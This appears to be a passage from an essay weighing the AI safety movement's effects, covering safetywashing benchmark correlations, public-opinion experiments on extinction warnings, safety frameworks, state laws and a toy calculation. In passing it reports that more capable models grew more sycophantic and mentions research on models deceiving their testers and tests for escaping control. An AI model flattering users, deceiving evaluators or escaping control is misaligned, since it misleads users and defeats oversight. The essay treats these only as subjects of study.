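A lab can also present ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how easy this is. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model. (This score is the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, here 70.8%.) They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer.

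| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
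| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the first five tests in the table mostly measure how capable a model is. GPQA was meant for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but labs soon quoted GPQA scores to show how capable their models were.

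The gap between moral knowledge and behaviour is more worrying. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but also more sycophantic. Claude Mythos 5 showed a similar gap in the UK AI Security Institute's replays.

The correlation Ren and colleagues found across models from 2024 and earlier shows that a lab could improve many of its safety scores just by training a bigger model. It can't show that safety research made any of those models more capable, so it is better evidence that some safety claims mislead people than that safety research speeds up AI. The criticism also came from inside the movement, since several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

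### What extinction warnings do to listeners

People who study discrimination and other present harms of AI often complain that talk of extinction uses up attention, talent and money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing.

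The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more than extinction whatever they had read. The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and in the third experiment the effect was small, positive and not significant.

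This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry. A foundation does have a fixed budget, though, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For research, Roytburg and Miller provide a rough check. Their sample from 2020 to 2025 contained 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety research had hardly displaced ethics research. But two of their twelve conferences specialise in ethics, and nobody knows how many more ethics papers there would have been if safety had attracted less money.

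Warnings about AI can change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and found that their views changed substantially. Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms or as a set of mechanisms, and the choice of words made no substantial difference. Readers seem to respond to the message rather than the wording, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion raised its median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded from 50% to 70%. People who go to such a talk are hardly typical, as their initial estimate of 50% suggests.

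Getting people to act is harder. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which harms from AI would make them willing to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction, which came last, 14. The index seems to compare the harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act.

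The post gives examples from outside the trial. About 300 people attended PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Local opposition, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise, stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction in 2025. Some developers will build elsewhere, but the local campaigners have probably obstructed the industry more than Yudkowsky has.

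In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigners should talk to the public about harms closer to home. That is sensible advice for reaching the general public, but warnings about extinction have worked better on small, influential audiences. The EA Forum post credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. The paper's trial also took place six months before Coxon's resignation, and warnings about extinction might score higher now.

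### Backlash and radical flanks

Warnings may also turn some people against safety measures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that if AI safety becomes closely tied to predictions of extinction, people who reject those predictions may resist safety measures too. They present this as a danger but didn't measure it. AI companies and their investors have organised against regulation, but they had commercial reasons to do so.

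Social scientists have measured a related effect in other movements, whose more extreme groups they call a "radical flank". Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about one activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group might want better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals, and might march peacefully or douse meat lorries in blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

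Radical tactics by the first group made the second, moderate group look more reasonable. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group was 73.15 when the first group damaged property and threw stones, and 69.31 when it marched peacefully. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical.

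Yudkowsky has radical aims and peaceful tactics. If these results carry over to AI, his demand for a worldwide halt should do little to help or harm people who want milder rules, but should make MIRI less popular. He may do better than these results suggest, because polls suggest far more people are willing to give up superintelligence than to give up meat.

The results for radical tactics are less reassuring than they look. Participants read about the two groups a few minutes apart, which encouraged them to contrast the two, and no opponent was telling them that the groups were the same. In the argument over AI, opponents often tell people this. Pete Hegseth, for example, brought effective altruism into a dispute about a military contract.

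Studies of disruptive protest point in a similar direction. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but didn't measurably reduce support for action on climate change. When Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in 2022, the share of people in Britain who supported the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But people who had little sympathy for moderate groups beforehand tended to support climate policies less as they became more aware of the protests. Blocking a road is very different from firebombing someone's home, so these studies are a poor guide to the effects of the attack on Altman.

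### Research, testing and safety frameworks

Defenders of the community point first to the rapid growth of safety research, though the community can't claim all of it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an old engineering problem. The smallest of their eight categories, undesirable behaviour, includes work on machines that accept correction, a problem MIRI studied for years. But they counted papers on making AI "robust", which brought in many researchers with no interest in superintelligence, and they left out LessWrong, where much of the community's work appears. Their search also ended in November 2023.

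The community has a stronger claim to credit for particular topics, such as whether a model might deceive the people testing it, and for having funded this work when few others would. It is harder to say how much the work has improved safety. In Navaie's small pilot study, only four of ten alignment papers reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack, which matters most if a single failure could be fatal.

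The community's influence on testing and safety frameworks is easier to trace. METR, which now has evaluators inside Anthropic, grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. METR helped develop the idea that a lab should say in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by May 2024. Labs would surely do some testing without the community, because companies test products for ordinary faults, but it is much less likely that they would test for a model's ability to escape control.

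These frameworks began as voluntary promises, which a company could weaken whenever a competitor got ahead.

### State laws and public opinion

State laws have made some of those promises legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. According to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier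 AI* (July 2026). The audits may matter more than the fines, because an outsider will be able to check whether a company is following its own framework.

The community contributed fairly directly to the Californian law. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped SB 53. California often regulates technology companies and would probably have passed some AI law without the community, but that law might have covered chatbots and deepfakes and left out catastrophic risks.

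Public support for limits on AI is broad, and the community probably caused little of it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten respondents supported human oversight. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with statements like these, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, a British poll that did mention a drawback, found that 89% of 1,928 adults wanted AI products proved safe before release, "even if this slows things down".

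Most of these people aren't thinking about extinction. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings were becoming more frequent. The community seems to have supplied much of the content of the new laws, with a good deal of the political support coming from voters who had other worries.

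### A toy calculation

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the community's overall effect, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that advocacy of every kind, including founding labs, adds 10 percentage points to the chance that powerful AI turns out safely, but also makes it arrive three years sooner. Each lost year lowers that chance, because researchers and governments have less time to prepare.

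The community has done some good if each lost year subtracts 2 points, since 10 − (3 × 2) = +4, but it has made things worse if each subtracts 4, since 10 − (3 × 4) = −2. The two effects cancel out at about 3.3 points a year.

Nobody knows any of the three quantities. The 10 points depend on whether frameworks, laws and research would prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The three years depend on what Google and others would have done without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Human feedback would add very little to those three years. Even on the critic's estimate of 16 weeks, at 2 points a year, the whole effect of ChatGPT would raise the risk by about 0.6 points.

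The value of a year is perhaps the hardest to estimate, and it surely changes over time. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems. If he is right, losing a year in 2015 mattered much less than losing one just before superintelligence would. Someone who thinks alignment needs several decades might also put a low value on three extra years, unless governments would use them to arrange a halt.

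The model also leaves out the benefits of getting powerful AI sooner. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. So even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a simple count of lives would justify giving up only about 0.75 percentage points of safety to get it a year earlier.

Adding all the advocacy together can also hide that one strategy helped and another did harm. Suppose that campaigning from outside contributed 2 of the 10 points and didn't speed anything up, while working from inside contributed the other 8 points and caused all three lost years. If each lost year subtracts 4 points, campaigning did 2 points of good and working from inside did a net 4 points of harm. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the campaign reached its biggest audience when a lab employee resigned and his former colleagues said he was right.
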